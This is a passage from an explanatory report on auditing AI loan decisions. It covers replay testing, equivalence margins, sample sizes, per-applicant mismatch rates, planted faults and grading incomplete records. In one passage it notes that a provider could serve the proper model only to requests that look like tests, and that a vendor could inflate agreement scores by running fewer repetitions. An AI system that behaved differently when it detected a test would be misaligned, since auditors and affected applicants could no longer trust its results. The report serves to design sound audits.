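A passed tolerance test therefore does not show that two kernels are interchangeable. But Chen measured the outputs of individual layers, not decisions, and most decisions may be unaffected. Near 0.7, one step in BF16 is about 0.004. A fault that lowers a final score by one step would leave a score of 0.70 far above a cutoff of 0.55, but could bring a score of 0.552 below it.

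This reasoning works for a formula with a known limit on the error in its final score, but not for a language model, where rounding can change which of two nearly tied words the model picks. For a language model, a reviewer should check whether the decision stays the same across repeated runs rather than infer this from the size of the rounding errors.

### Finding no difference is not enough

A lender may also want to show that a restored system behaves like the original across many applications. Suppose it replays 400 past applications, and 12 change from approval to denial while eight change from denial to approval. The denial rate rises by 1 percentage point, with a standard 95 percent confidence interval from −1.2 to 3.2 points. Because the interval includes zero, the lender might report "no significant difference".

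*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains why this is a mistake. A test can fail to find a difference because there is none worth mentioning or because there are too few data. With only ten applications, the lender would almost never find a significant difference, however badly it had restored the system.

To show equivalence, the lender must first set a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. It then runs two one-sided tests (TOST), one to rule out a true difference above the upper margin and one to rule out a true difference below the lower margin. At the usual 5 percent level, the lender shows equivalence if the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between the two margins.

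With a margin of 2 points either way, the results are:

| Applications | Changed decisions | 90% interval for the change in the denial rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | −0.8 to 2.8 points | Inconclusive |
| 4,000 | 200 | 0.4 to 1.6 points | Equivalent within 2 points |

In the larger test, the interval does not include zero, so the lender can be fairly sure that the systems differ. The lender can also be fairly sure that the difference in their denial rates is below 2 points.

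There is no general rule for choosing the margin. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking how large a difference would change what someone does, and whether the field has a standard. In drug testing, for example, two products count as bioequivalent if the 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio of their geometric means lies between 0.80 and 1.25. A lender has to justify its own margin before it sees the results.

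Developers of language models rarely do this. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 public claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None had set a numerical margin in advance or published the individual answers that others would need to check the claim on the same tasks.

Singh also gives a formula for the number of cases a test needs. For an 80 percent chance of passing when the true average difference is zero, it comes to about

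n = 6.18 × d / m²

Here *d* is the share of cases in which the two systems disagree and *m* is the margin. With 5 percent disagreement and a margin of 2 points, the lender needs 773 cases (6.18 × 0.05 / 0.0004). Halving the margin to 1 point would require four times as many.

In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of a model differed by only 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematics questions. But 9.1 percent of answers changed from right to wrong and 8.5 percent from wrong to right. Because so many answers changed, a test with a 2-point margin would have needed 2,730 questions.

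The lender's successful test has the same weakness as evidence about individuals. Its denial rate hardly moved, but 200 applicants got a different decision.

### How many replays are enough

A more direct measure is the share of replays that fail to match the original decision. Suppose the lender picks 300 past decisions at random, replays each once and finds no mismatch. If the true mismatch rate were 1 percent, the chance of 300 matches would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 percent. The lender can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1 percent.

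If more than about 30 replays produce no mismatches, dividing 3 by the number of replays gives the approximate upper limit on the mismatch rate at 95 percent confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula that also works for other confidence levels. At 99 percent confidence, the limit for 300 replays with no mismatches is about 1.5 percent.

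A mismatch rate of 1 percent may still be too high, since it would mean 1,000 mismatches a year for a lender that makes 100,000 decisions. Small tests can easily miss differences this rare. In Han's credit experiment, the refreshed model changed about 1.2 percent of decisions. A tester who compared 30 random applications would have had a 70 percent chance of finding no change. With 300 applications, the chance would have been about 3 percent.

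The calculation assumes that the replays are independent. Running a deterministic system 300 times on one application gives the same result each time, so it counts as only one observation. If the system is not deterministic, repeated runs show how often the result changes for that applicant, but not for others. Replays run on one quiet afternoon may also miss mismatches that occur only when the server is busy.

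*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before trusting a count of zero. The same question applies to a test that finds no differences between the reconstructed and original decisions. If the tester compared only the final labels, 300 matches don't show whether the agent used the same evidence.

Results also depend on how often the tester repeats each case. Suppose a system returns one label 90 percent of the time and another label 10 percent of the time. The chance that all runs agree is

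- 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 73 percent for three runs
- 0.9⁸ + 0.1⁸ = 43 percent for eight runs

A test with more repetitions has more chances to find a difference, even when the system is the same. A vendor could therefore raise its unanimity score by running fewer repetitions. *Replayable Financial Agents* recommends comparing systems on the same number of runs or adjusting for the difference. Three matching replays of one case are weak evidence because, at 95 percent confidence, they rule out only mismatch rates above 63 percent.

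### One applicant's case

An applicant's replay can be much less reliable than a low average mismatch rate suggests. Suppose a lender replays 10,000 decisions and finds 100 mismatches, all among the 500 applicants whose scores were closest to the cutoff. The mismatch rate is 1 percent overall but 20 percent for those 500. The average overstates the risk of a mismatch for an applicant with a score of 0.70 and greatly understates it for one with a score of 0.552. The lender should therefore report both the average and the rate for similar cases, including cases at a similar distance from the cutoff.

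Individual answers can also change while the average stays stable, as they did in Verma's test of prefix caching. Reviewing an applicant's complaint usually requires comparing the replay of her own case with its record.

If the system makes random choices, the tester should replay an applicant's case many times. Suppose the restored system denies her application in 60 runs out of 100 and approves it in 40. The replay may still be accurate, because the original system may have been just as unpredictable. In that case, the applicant learns that her denial depended partly on chance. A single replay would not have shown this, whatever its result.

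### Who should run the test

The lender knows its system best and should test it first, but it has an interest in the result. It could choose easy cases, a generous tolerance or unusually noisy "honest" runs. The reviewer, or an expert the reviewer trusts, should therefore approve the rule and pick the cases. For routine checks, the lender should not know the cases in advance. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a provider could run the proper model for requests that look like tests and a cheaper one for everything else.

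The tester should also plant some faults, such as an altered model version or a record with a missing approval. If the replay still passes with these faults, a pass on the real cases is weak evidence of equivalence. Chen ran the experiment because the checks had previously run only on kernels that everyone presumed to be correct.

Ren and colleagues propose dividing the work when a firm makes too many decisions for people to review. Ordinary software keeps the records, runs the replays and compares the firm's books with outside sources. A language model can then select suspicious cases and draft findings, but each statement must cite the records that support it, and a person in internal audit or at the supervisor must sign off. Without this division, a language model's report on another model would itself be unverified. Ren and colleagues also want audits to report how often replays match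 and why some don't.

### When nobody can replay the decision

Sometimes the old model is gone or the tool responses are missing, and the reviewer has to work out which questions they can answer from the surviving records. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* estimates that the logs the EU's AI Act requires can expire about twenty times sooner than the procedures in which someone may need them.

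*DEMM-Bench* (2026), a test of whether records contain enough evidence about an agent's decisions, uses five grades that suit this purpose:

| Grade | Example from the loan denial |
|---|---|
| Sufficient | The record names the officer who confirmed this applicant's file |
| Partial | An officer confirmed a file that day, but the record does not say which one |
| Opaque | The provider's log may cover the decision, but the lender cannot see the relevant part |
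| Structurally unfillable | The log format has no place for an officer's name |
| Conflicting | The log names one officer and an email names another |

The reviewer should grade each question separately, because the lender may have sufficient evidence that an officer confirmed the file but none about how the model weighed the applicant's debts. The remedy also depends on the grade. The lender might resolve a conflict by asking the two officers, but it can fix a missing field only for future decisions.

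Other evidence can narrow the possibilities. For example, if reviewers know the most the update could have changed a score, they may be able to tell that the old score was above the cutoff, but not which facts had counted most.

If a question remains open, the reviewer can conclude that the lender has not shown how it made the decision. This does not mean that the decision was wrong or biased. Whether the lender loses as a result depends on who has the burden of proof and why the evidence is missing. The reviewer may also be able to order a new decision, which the lender could make with its current model and proper records.
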